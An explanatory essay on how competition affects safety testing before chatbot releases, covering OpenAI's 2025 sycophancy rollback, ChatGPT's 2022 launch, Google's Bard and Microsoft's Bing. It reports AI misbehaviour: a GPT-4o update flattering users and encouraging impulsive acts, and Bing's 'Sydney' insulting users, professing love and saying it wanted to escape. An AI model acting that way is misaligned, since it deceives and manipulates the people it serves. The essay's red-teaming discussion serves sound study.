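# Competition and safety testing in the release of consumer chatbots

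## How a chatbot release is decided and where testing fits

A consumer chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text, and the companies replace or revise these models several times a year. Each new version requires a release decision, the choice to make it available to the public on a given date. Before that date, the company tests the model to learn how good it is and what harm it might do. Rivals face the same choice in the same months, so a company that tests for another few weeks may see a competitor launch first.

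The worry is that this pressure cuts safety testing short. To judge whether it did in a particular case, one has to know what the testing normally involves and which results can delay a launch.

### From trained model to public product

OpenAI described its release process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published in May after it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. This is the company's own account, but much of it consists of admissions, which a company has little reason to invent.

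OpenAI starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next word in a text, and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Separate reward signals may score correctness, safety, how much users like a reply, and how well it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The relative weight of these signals shapes the finished model's behaviour, so adding a new signal can change that behaviour even if the others stay the same. For an update, OpenAI's teams try out many small adjustments separately, combine the promising ones into a single candidate, and then evaluate that candidate for launch.

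The candidate then goes through several checks. The company runs automated question sets, and experienced staff talk with the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully. The last check is an A/B test, in which the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and habits with those of users who keep the old one. If the results satisfy the people in charge, rollout to everyone can be quick. The rollout of the April 2025 update took two days.

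A blocking test is one whose failure stops or delays the release, while other tests only add to the record. OpenAI's account shows fairly clearly which tests were blocking in the spring of 2025.

| Check | What it looked for | Its force in the launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse evaluations | Direct harm by a malicious user | Blocking |
| Frontier-risk tests (most advanced models only) | Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Blocking until safeguards suffice |
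| Red teaming (most advanced models and risky new products) | Known harms and new ones | Carried weight in the final decision |
| Questions on suicide and health | Poor answers in high-stakes situations | Part of the safety evaluations; blocking status unclear |
| Hallucination and deception evaluations | Invented facts, misleading answers | Mostly tracked |
| Capability and personality evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, general usefulness | Evidence for or against launch |
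| Staff "vibe checks" | Anything that felt wrong | Advisory |
| A/B test | Whether users preferred the new version | Evidence, and persuasive in April 2025 |

OpenAI could therefore block a launch because the model helped a would-be attacker, but it described no formal rule for blocking one because the model made things up or flattered its users. It had no dedicated launch test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. It promised afterwards to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test results were good.

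Even when a test can block a release, people make the final decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. Under this policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI (2024) described much the same arrangement. Companies apply blocking tests of this kind to themselves, and the executives who apply them are also responsible for the company's growth.

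### Three things called safety testing

When a company announces that it has tested a model for safety, it may mean any of three rather different activities.

Tests for catastrophic misuse are the most formal. OpenAI's 2025 framework counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It focuses on three abilities: biological and chemical work, cyberattack, and the improvement of AI by AI. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic training enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development.

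Testing against these thresholds begins with automated evaluations, which are reported to the Safety Advisory Group. The group may conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it may ask for a "deep dive", which can include laboratory studies and outside experts. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. They treat the score as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets a lower bar for the harms it covers, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. It rules out deployment while the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level.

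External evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models, work mostly on these large risks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists independent evaluations, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their field. For GPT-5, some outside teams received versions without the usual safeguards, and several could read the model's written-out reasoning. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors regardless of their results, but its contracts require them to submit their findings for approval before publishing. An earlier academic survey, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), warned that auditors who depend on a developer for early access may fear losing it if they report something unflattering. It proposed that a neutral board decide who gets access, whereas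 under OpenAI's terms the company itself decides.

Chatbots can also harm ordinary users when no attacker is involved. A person in a mental health crisis may get a bad answer, someone may act on an invented medical fact, or a lonely user may come to depend on the program. This harm usually happens to one person at a time, so it may never come near a threshold of thousands of deaths, or even fifty. OpenAI tested answers about suicide and health in 2025, but its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the launch process. The company also admitted that it had been slow to notice how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

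Developers also check behaviour and tone, such as whether the model is courteous, consistent or too eager to please. OpenAI largely treated these as questions of product quality, relying on staff judgement and user ratings. But they can also involve harm to users. A model that flatters may also validate a user's doubts, fuel anger or encourage an impulsive act, and OpenAI reported that its April 2025 update did all three.

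A company can be careful in one of these areas and hasty in another. OpenAI issued its revised framework, which includes thresholds for weapons and cyberattack, on 15 April 2025. Ten days later it finished rolling out an update that expert testers had found slightly "off" and that no launch test had examined for flattery. So "they tested it for months" and "they rushed it" can both be true of the same release, depending on which tests one means.

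### New models, updates and features

The amount of scrutiny also depends on what a company is releasing, and a new flagship model gets the most. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model (one of the most capable) that it plans to release outside the company. Big launches come with a system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards.

An update to a live model gets less testing than a new model. OpenAI's framework covers an incremental update only if it brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability, and a model derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. This is sensible for weapons risk, since a small adjustment seldom turns a harmless model into a dangerous one. But someone has to notice the unexpected increase before the fuller testing applies, and none of these criteria cover how a chatbot talks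 to its users, so an update can change that for all of them and still fall outside the framework. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that focused on personality and helpfulness. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

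The framework applies to a significant new feature if it makes the earlier capability or safeguards report no longer reasonably applicable, as when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model. Other features change the experience without adding any dangerous ability. One is memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on what a user has told it before. OpenAI found that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it broadly increased sycophancy.

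### What speed buys and what delay buys

An earlier launch brings users, who provide revenue and data. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on ChatGPT's replies to compare versions and as a reward signal in training, so a larger audience provides more material for the next model. Public use also reveals faults that no one thought to test for. This is the main argument for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models early and correcting them based on what happens. Because the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can usually perform a rollback, replacing a released version with an earlier one.

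Before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. The prospectus also warned that Anthropic's models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these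 passages show that Anthropic sees risks in both slowing down and moving too fast, but they give little indication of how large either risk is.

The effect on staff is harder to document. Anthropic also lists the loss of key employees among its risks. A release date might affect that risk, because people who have spent months on a model want others to use it, and a rival that ships sooner may look like a better place to work.

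A delay lengthens the testing window, the time testers have with a model before its release, and leaves more time to fix the problems they find. Some work takes longer than a few days. OpenAI's outside review of its methods for gpt-oss, a model that it released for anyone to download, took several weeks and led to changes in the tests. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. In May 2024 OpenAI promised to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". Eleven months later its revised framework called for automated evaluations that could keep up with more frequent releases. The two aims are compatible but in tension, because automated tests save time by leaving the slower methods for occasional use. Extra time also does not help if nobody runs the relevant test,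 so another month of weapons evaluations would not have caught ChatGPT's flattery of users in April 2025.

OpenAI's written policy allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. The reasoning is that the danger already exists by then, so OpenAI's own caution prevents less of it. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Even with these limits, the policy makes a competitor's conduct a legitimate reason for changing the standard that a model has to meet.

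The best-known early delay came before chatbots were a mass product. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam, and called the decision an experiment that the company was not sure was right. MIT Technology Review reported that August that OpenAI had revised its stance in May to a "staged release", which for GPT-2 meant publishing larger and larger versions of the model. The term can also mean giving access to small groups first and widening it in steps. OpenAI released the next two sizes in May and August and the full model in November, while selected research partners studied the versions still withheld.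 Researchers at Cornell University measured how credible people found the model's text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. When OpenAI released the full model, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which could mean that the delay had worked or that the danger had been slight all along.

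## ChatGPT, November 2022: a launch prompted by a rumour

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks after its executives told staff to release a chatbot. The company had spent the year on GPT-4, its next large language model, and had planned to release it with a chat assistant in early 2023. By most accounts, it brought the chatbot forward and ran it on an older model because its leaders feared that Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, would release one first. No one has shown that Anthropic was about to release anything.

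### The order to ship

The earliest detailed account is a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, which Picciano (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* Roose relied on anonymous current and former OpenAI employees. They said that in mid-November an executive announced that a free chatbot would be released to the public in two weeks. The news confused some staff, since GPT-4 was nearly ready after months of testing. Some executives worried that rival companies would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4. They also reasoned that releasing an old model quickly would bring in feedback they could use to improve the new one. So the staff returned to an unreleased chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, an improved version of the company's 2020 model GPT-3, and released it in thirteen days.

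Roose did not say which rivals the executives had in mind, but a June 2026 Reuters report, republished by Inside Retail, named Anthropic. Four unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI had at one point considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. They said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then heard rumours of Anthropic's project and wanted OpenAI to have its own chatbot as soon as possible. One source recalled the sudden feeling that "we got to ship this in two weeks".

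Forbes had published an account of the launch that left out Anthropic in February 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025). In that account, Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on assistants for particular fields. OpenAI returned to the chatbot in November, after those assistants failed to catch on inside the company and as the image generator Stable Diffusion and similar tools were setting off a boom elsewhere in AI.

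These accounts fit together fairly well. Forbes explains why OpenAI returned to a product it had set aside, and the rumour explains why it had to launch within a fortnight. Roose's column, written two months after the launch, and the Reuters report both describe a fear of being upstaged, so that fear seems reasonably well established. Only the Reuters sources name Anthropic, and they were speaking three and a half years later, when the two companies were competing to go public and a story about their rivalry had more appeal. Even by their account, the rumour brought the launch forward by only about four months.

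### How a wrong guess about a rival can set a date

The rumour was partly true. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. But according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it had decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. If that is right, OpenAI's leaders guessed wrongly that the chatbot would soon be on the market.

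They did not need to be sure of the guess to act on it. Suppose a company puts the chance that a rival will launch first at *p*, expects to lose *L* if that happens, and expects to lose *C* by hurrying its own launch. Hurrying is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If coming second would be ten times as damaging as hurrying, any chance above one in ten is enough. In November 2022 *C* must have looked so small to OpenAI that a rumour was enough reason to hurry. The chatbot already existed in some form, the underlying model was already on sale to software developers, and few people expected the public to take much notice.

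A company that wrongly waits finds out when its rival launches, but one that hurries because of a false rumour may never discover its mistake, because its own launch changes what the rival does next. Anthropic released Claude a few months after ChatGPT, which could easily have looked to someone at OpenAI like proof that the rumour had been right.

Even if Anthropic had known about the mistake, it could not easily have corrected it. OpenAI would have had little reason to believe a denial, because Anthropic could have issued one whether or not it planned to launch. Outsiders also cannot easily tell a finished model that a company has decided to hold back from one it is preparing to launch.

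### A "low-key research preview"

The launch was so quiet that many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened, according to a November 2023 article in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). Some of those who knew had started a betting pool on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. The phrase "low-key research preview" became an office joke, and staff put it on laptop stickers.

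They had some reason to expect little. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had released a chatbot called BlenderBot months earlier, and it had flopped. Meta had also withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days. OpenAI's staff had long been using the technology behind their own chatbot. In the passage Willison quoted, Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it".

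Low expectations matter because companies match the amount of review to what they think is at stake. A company releasing a "research preview" to a few tens of thousands of curious people may see little need to brief every safety team, plan for schools, or think much about who will rely on the answers. Two months later, according to the column that Picciano reprinted, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users. Some were using it for makeshift therapy sessions, and school districts, including New York City's, had banned it to stop pupils from handing in its work. Google had declared a "code red", and Microsoft was planning to build OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. Altman was warning users not to rely on ChatGPT "for anything important right now".

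### What OpenAI had tested

OpenAI had tested the model to some extent. Four people who built ChatGPT described the preparations in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an interview for MIT Technology Review (Heaven, 2023). They were employees talking about their company's successful product, but they were fairly frank about its faults.

The argument for releasing ChatGPT was based on GPT-3.5 already being in use. OpenAI had offered models from the GPT-3.5 family for almost a year through its API, a service that lets developers build a model into their own software. ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5 trained further on conversations, using people's judgements of which replies were better. It was not much more capable than its predecessors on standard benchmarks, so the team prepared it for release as it had earlier models and considered the bar it had set for them sufficient. Sandhini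 Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that public use had shown GPT-3.5 to be "already safe enough".

OpenAI also did some red teaming. Jan Leike, who led the team working to make AI do what its users intend, said that everybody at the company had tried to break the model and that outside groups had done the same. Trusted users had early access, and testers had been trying earlier versions for a few months. The red teaming found unwanted outputs, but only ones that GPT-3.5 also produced.

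John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the closest thing to a test that could have blocked the launch. The team's biggest concern was that the model made things up. Other models with the same fault were already available, so the team reasoned that ChatGPT would be "good to go" if it beat those models on factual accuracy and safety. "Limited evaluations" before the launch suggested that it was slightly better on both, and OpenAI went ahead.

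So the fortnight does not seem to have cut short a longer programme of tests. These accounts mention no test that OpenAI had planned for the chatbot and then dropped, although The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that some staff doubted whether it was ready. Haste does not fully explain ChatGPT's looser behaviour either. Earlier in 2022 OpenAI had put heavy restrictions on its image generator DALL-E 2, and Roose reported that Altman and some other executives had found them paternalistic. They gave ChatGPT more freedom to discuss politics, sex and religion, and might well have done so on any schedule.

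OpenAI compared ChatGPT's answers with those of older models, but the comparison was weak because the older models had reached people mainly through developers, while ChatGPT was a free website open to anyone. A false medical claim that appears once in ten thousand conversations is a rare nuisance in a developers' tool, but with millions of conversations a day it appears hundreds of times. Agarwal acknowledged something close to this when she said that ChatGPT's popularity had made known problems "really bubble up and become critical". Another month of the same tests would mostly have found faults that the team already knew about and had judged tolerable for a small audience.

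The team did learn unexpected things from the public. Schulman had underestimated how much people would probe the model's politics, and thought OpenAI could have collected its training data differently. Leike doubted that anyone could foresee the real safety problems before release, a view that is a large part of OpenAI's case for iterative deployment.

### The directors who read about it on Twitter

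OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and had the power to dismiss Altman, which it used a year later. Nobody told the board about ChatGPT in advance, according to Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who was a director from 2021 to late 2023. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on a podcast in May 2024, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She gave this as one example of how, in her account, Altman had withheld information from the board for years. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, responded that the company was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues", but did not dispute her account in the words quoted by South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*.

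Toner repeated the account under oath in 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and his side wanted to show that management had concealed important decisions from the board, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Jurors watched a video of her deposition on 6 May. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the trial live for The Verge, reported her saying that she had learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter and had not been surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board do its job. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about a launch of that size happening without any communication.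 Zilis was Musk's witness and his lawyers were representing her, so her wording deserves some caution, but she and Toner agree that the board was not told beforehand. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but that outcome does not make Toner's account of the launch false.

One defence is that nobody at OpenAI thought the launch important enough to report to the board. Brockman's remark to Forbes and the betting pool both support this, and boards do not expect to hear about every demo. If even the safety staff had missed the launch, the directors were hardly singled out. Toner's own lack of surprise suggests that OpenAI habitually told the board little, not that it planned to hide this product.

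But Altman and his executives had just rearranged the company's plans to avoid being beaten, which suggests they thought the product mattered. On launch day Altman called ChatGPT an "early demo", but he also wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think". Even if the defence is true, directors who hear only about the launches that management considers important depend on management's forecasts for their oversight. In this case, the most optimistic guess in the betting pool was too low by a factor of more than ten.

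Warning the board might not have changed the launch date. Directors who heard in mid-November about a research preview of an existing model might well have approved it. Their concern came from what ChatGPT later became, and nobody has produced evidence that any of them would have asked for more testing beforehand. Toner also testified that there is no clear-cut way to test such models for safety, since building them is "more like alchemy than chemistry".

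### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

While OpenAI was hurrying, Anthropic had a chatbot that it was choosing not to sell. In March 2023 Anthropic said it had prioritised research on the model over deployment. It added that it generally avoided publishing work that made models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in the field, and warned that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more direct in a February 2026 podcast interview, reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He said Anthropic had worried that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely.

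Anthropic, which benefits from the story, made both statements after ChatGPT's success. A company that was simply slow would have good reason to describe its slowness as caution. Still, the 2023 statement appeared within months of the events, and the rumour that reached OpenAI is some evidence that Anthropic had a working chatbot to hold back.

Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said it had lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Nobody has put a figure on the loss, and Claude might have flopped as BlenderBot did. One rough measure is the time Anthropic spent catching up with OpenAI, which was about three years according to a Reuters report republished by Inside Retail. Anthropic pulled ahead in late 2025 with a programming tool for business customers, not a consumer chatbot.

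### Restraint as a costly signal

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors used Anthropic's choice as an example in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). To explain how governments can tell whether a company or another state means what it says about AI, they relied on costly signals, an idea from the study of international relations. CSET defined a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will lose money, reputation or political standing if it fails to keep its word. Signals that are costly to send or to go back on are more believable because an insincere sender would be less willing to accept the loss.

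The paper sorted such signals by how the sender pays:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- *Sunk costs* are paid at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- *Installment costs* fall due over time, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- *Reducible costs* are paid early, but the sender can earn them back, as with an investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

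Toner and her co-authors classed Anthropic's withholding of Claude as an installment cost, because Anthropic kept losing possible revenue for as long as it waited. They wrote that by delaying until another company had released something similar, Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". The Decoder quoted this line in *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. They were criticising the scramble that followed ChatGPT's release, and did not quite accuse OpenAI of cutting corners on ChatGPT itself.

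Altman objected strongly to the paper. He wrote to colleagues that he and Toner were not "on the same page on the damage of all this", and that any criticism from a director "carries a lot of weight", according to The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023). He considered the paper dangerous for OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition regulator, was scrutinising the company. Toner replied that it was an academic paper. She also emailed the other directors to alert them to it and offered to answer questions, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023). Altman then tried to have her removed from the board. She says he lied to other directors to do it. He reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. The dispute contributed to the board's decision to dismiss him in November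 2023, which it reversed within days.

In the reported exchanges, Altman complained about the harm the paper would do, but did not argue that it was mistaken about ChatGPT or Claude. His concern was fair, because a director who publicly praises a competitor's safety record at her own company's expense can do real damage, and a regulator may read her words as an admission.

A better objection is that the signal reached nobody in time. Anthropic did not publicly explain what it had done until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out. The paper was written mainly for policymakers, and holding the model back had some value as evidence of Anthropic's character for a government official reading it in late 2023, but none as a message to OpenAI in November 2022. OpenAI had heard about the model but not, it seems, about the decision to hold it back. An open promise in the summer of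 2022 not to launch first would have committed Anthropic and given Altman a reason to doubt the rumour. But it would also have revealed to every competitor that a working chatbot was possible, and Altman might have hurried anyway, since his executives were worried about more than one rival and wanted the feedback.

### What the delay bought

Amodei said of the decision to hold Claude back, "Probably the world gained a few months." That is plausible if Anthropic could have launched Claude in the summer of 2022 and the launch would have set off the same rush that ChatGPT did at the end of November. Anthropic used some of that time to do safety research on the model. But OpenAI may have brought ChatGPT forward from March because it heard about Claude, in which case Claude sped up the race even though it was unreleased.

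After ChatGPT launched on 30 November, holding Claude back could prevent little. Amodei described Anthropic's reasoning at that point as "Okay, the arms race has kicked off", which meant it could now release its own model. In its 2023 statement, the company put this more technically, saying that Claude was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use. OpenAI had justified ChatGPT in much the same way, by pointing to GPT-3.5. By this reasoning, every release makes the next one easier to defend, whichever company makes it, and a company that has resolved only not to go first can release its model as soon as another company does.

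## Bing Chat and Bard, 2023: the rivals' answer

Google had chatbots well before OpenAI released one. It announced Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2021, both large language models for conversation, and opened neither to the general public. It withheld even a demonstration of Meena, citing unsolved problems of safety and bias. Google opened a chatbot called Bard to the public within four months of ChatGPT's launch, against the written advice of some of its own reviewers. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had already launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, after missing complaints from users of an earlier version.

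### Why Google waited, and why it stopped

The fullest account of the change at Google is a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Employees said the company had been wary of the technology's power and of the ethical problems of building it into search. Google's engineers could find it hard to get access to the most advanced models, and often started by trying other companies' tools. Google had already been embarrassed in 2015, when its Photos service labelled pictures of a Black software developer and a friend as "gorillas". Three years later, the company said it had removed the search term instead of fixing the technology.

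Google probably had reasons for caution besides principle. In the winter of 2020–21 it had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, after a dispute over research on fairness, which a company that put ethics first would be unlikely to do. Its search business depended on people trusting its answers. A chatbot that invented facts could damage that business, and OpenAI had nothing comparable to lose. Google also had little to lose by waiting while no rival had a popular chatbot.

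Once ChatGPT was released, Google knew that a competitor had launched first, and in December 2022 its senior leaders declared a "code red". According to the employees, the leaders decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment".

That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles. Google scored its products in several categories to measure whether they were ready for release. Gennai told the group that child safety would still have to score 100 percent, but that other categories might not need to score so high. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch, instead of 99 percent.

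This is unusually direct evidence that competition lowered a standard as well as shortening a schedule. Gennai reportedly cited the need to release products faster, not any new finding about how much bias users could tolerate. The lower standard may still have been defensible, since no language model is free of bias and a company that insists on 99% may never release anything.

### Bard and the evaluation that did not block it

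Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. In Google's promotional demonstration, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers had taken such a picture with another telescope in 2004. As news of the mistake spread on 8 February, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. Investors may also have been reacting to a flat presentation Google gave that day. Android Authority's *Bard is 'cringeworthy' and 'worse than useless' Google employees claim* (2023) listed the demonstration among the chatbot's embarrassing missteps.

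Google employees had privately found more serious problems with Bard. In February, one wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Shortly before the public launch, Google asked employees to try the chatbot, and one called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death.

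In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation which concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled it. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards.

Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders had approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. A Google spokesperson said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams working on it.

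Even by Gennai's account, the reviewers could only advise. Leaders who were also responsible for the product could read their conclusion and launch anyway. Two employees told Bloomberg that most ethics reviews of Google's products were voluntary. The main exceptions were research papers, some of the cloud division's business, and sensitive areas such as biometrics and products for children.

Bloomberg's sources included people who had left Google over its treatment of ethics, and a company that asks staff to test a product is partly hoping for harsh comments. Some employees thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots, saw "some positive changes coming out of 'code red'". The report did not describe anyone being hurt by following Bard's advice. Most importantly, however,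 Google did not dispute in its reply that its reviewers had judged the product unready.

### What Microsoft tested

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched the new Bing to people on a waiting list. Its chat feature ran on a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release under its own name until March. Microsoft described its preparations in *The new Bing* (2023), a company document last updated that April, so some of the methods in it may date from after the launch.

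Microsoft's safety tests of Bing Chat were fairly extensive. The company began examining GPT-4 in late summer 2022 and worked with OpenAI to red-team the model without added safeguards, to find out what harmful replies it could produce. A second set of specialists then attacked the Bing product itself over many rounds, while other testers used it normally and looked for weaknesses.

Microsoft also automated part of the work:

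1. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful replies.
2. A second chatbot played the user and held those conversations with Bing.
3. GPT-4 labelled the results, following guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those its language experts used.
4. Staff refined the guidelines until the model's labels largely agreed with people's, and used the labels to calculate how often Bing's safeguards worked.

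Microsoft designed these measurements to detect harmful content, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), and claims that Bing's search results did not support.

### Insults and declarations of love

Within a week, users were posting conversations in which Bing became hostile. One user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing in Blackpool. Bing replied that the film was not out yet, gave the date as 12 February 2023, and then said that December 2022 was still in the future. In screenshots reproduced by Fortune (2023), it then claimed that the year was 2022 and told the user, "You have not been a good user."

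The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, the New York Times columnist who had also reported on ChatGPT's launch. The chatbot told him its name was Sydney, it wanted to escape from the search engine, and it was in love with him. It also claimed he was not happily married. According to GeekWire, Roose wrote that the exchange had unsettled him so deeply that he could not sleep afterwards.

Microsoft's executives presented the episode as a benefit of public testing. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Yusuf Mehdi, who ran consumer marketing, had made the general case to Axios that month: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

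But users outside the lab had already discovered the problem. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature, code-named "Sydney", in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after being compared with a robot called Sophia. When the user threatened to report it, Sydney allegedly replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed." The programmer Simon Willison (2023) found in the thread all the misbehaviour that became notorious the following February. Semafor reported that another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, and that the customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the product was.

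Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment when the magazine asked. The date of the post makes them more credible, though, since few people outside Microsoft had reason to invent a hostile chatbot named Sydney in November 2022. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, first wrote that a year of trials in several countries had produced "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. According to Semafor, he later conceded that his team seemed to have overlooked some complaints.

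### Why short tests missed it

In its account of the first week, quoted by GeekWire, Microsoft attributed the trouble to long sessions, typically those of 15 or more questions, in which Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone".

The way Bing worked makes this plausible. For each reply, the model received the user's latest message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a set of standing instructions from Microsoft. At the start of a session, the instructions and search results made up most of this input, but after twenty exchanges the conversation could be much longer than the instructions. A language model produces a likely continuation of the text it is given, so it is likely to continue a quarrel, and each hostile reply becomes part of the input for the next.

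If a fault of this kind takes fifteen turns to develop, a company could test ten million five-turn conversations without finding it. Longer conversations are also much harder to test thoroughly. Suppose a user's message at each turn can be one of only ten types, such as a follow-up question, a correction or an insult. Five turns allow 10⁵, or 100,000, different sequences, which a computer could work through. Fifteen turns allow 10¹⁵, or a million billion, so testers have to guess which ones matter.

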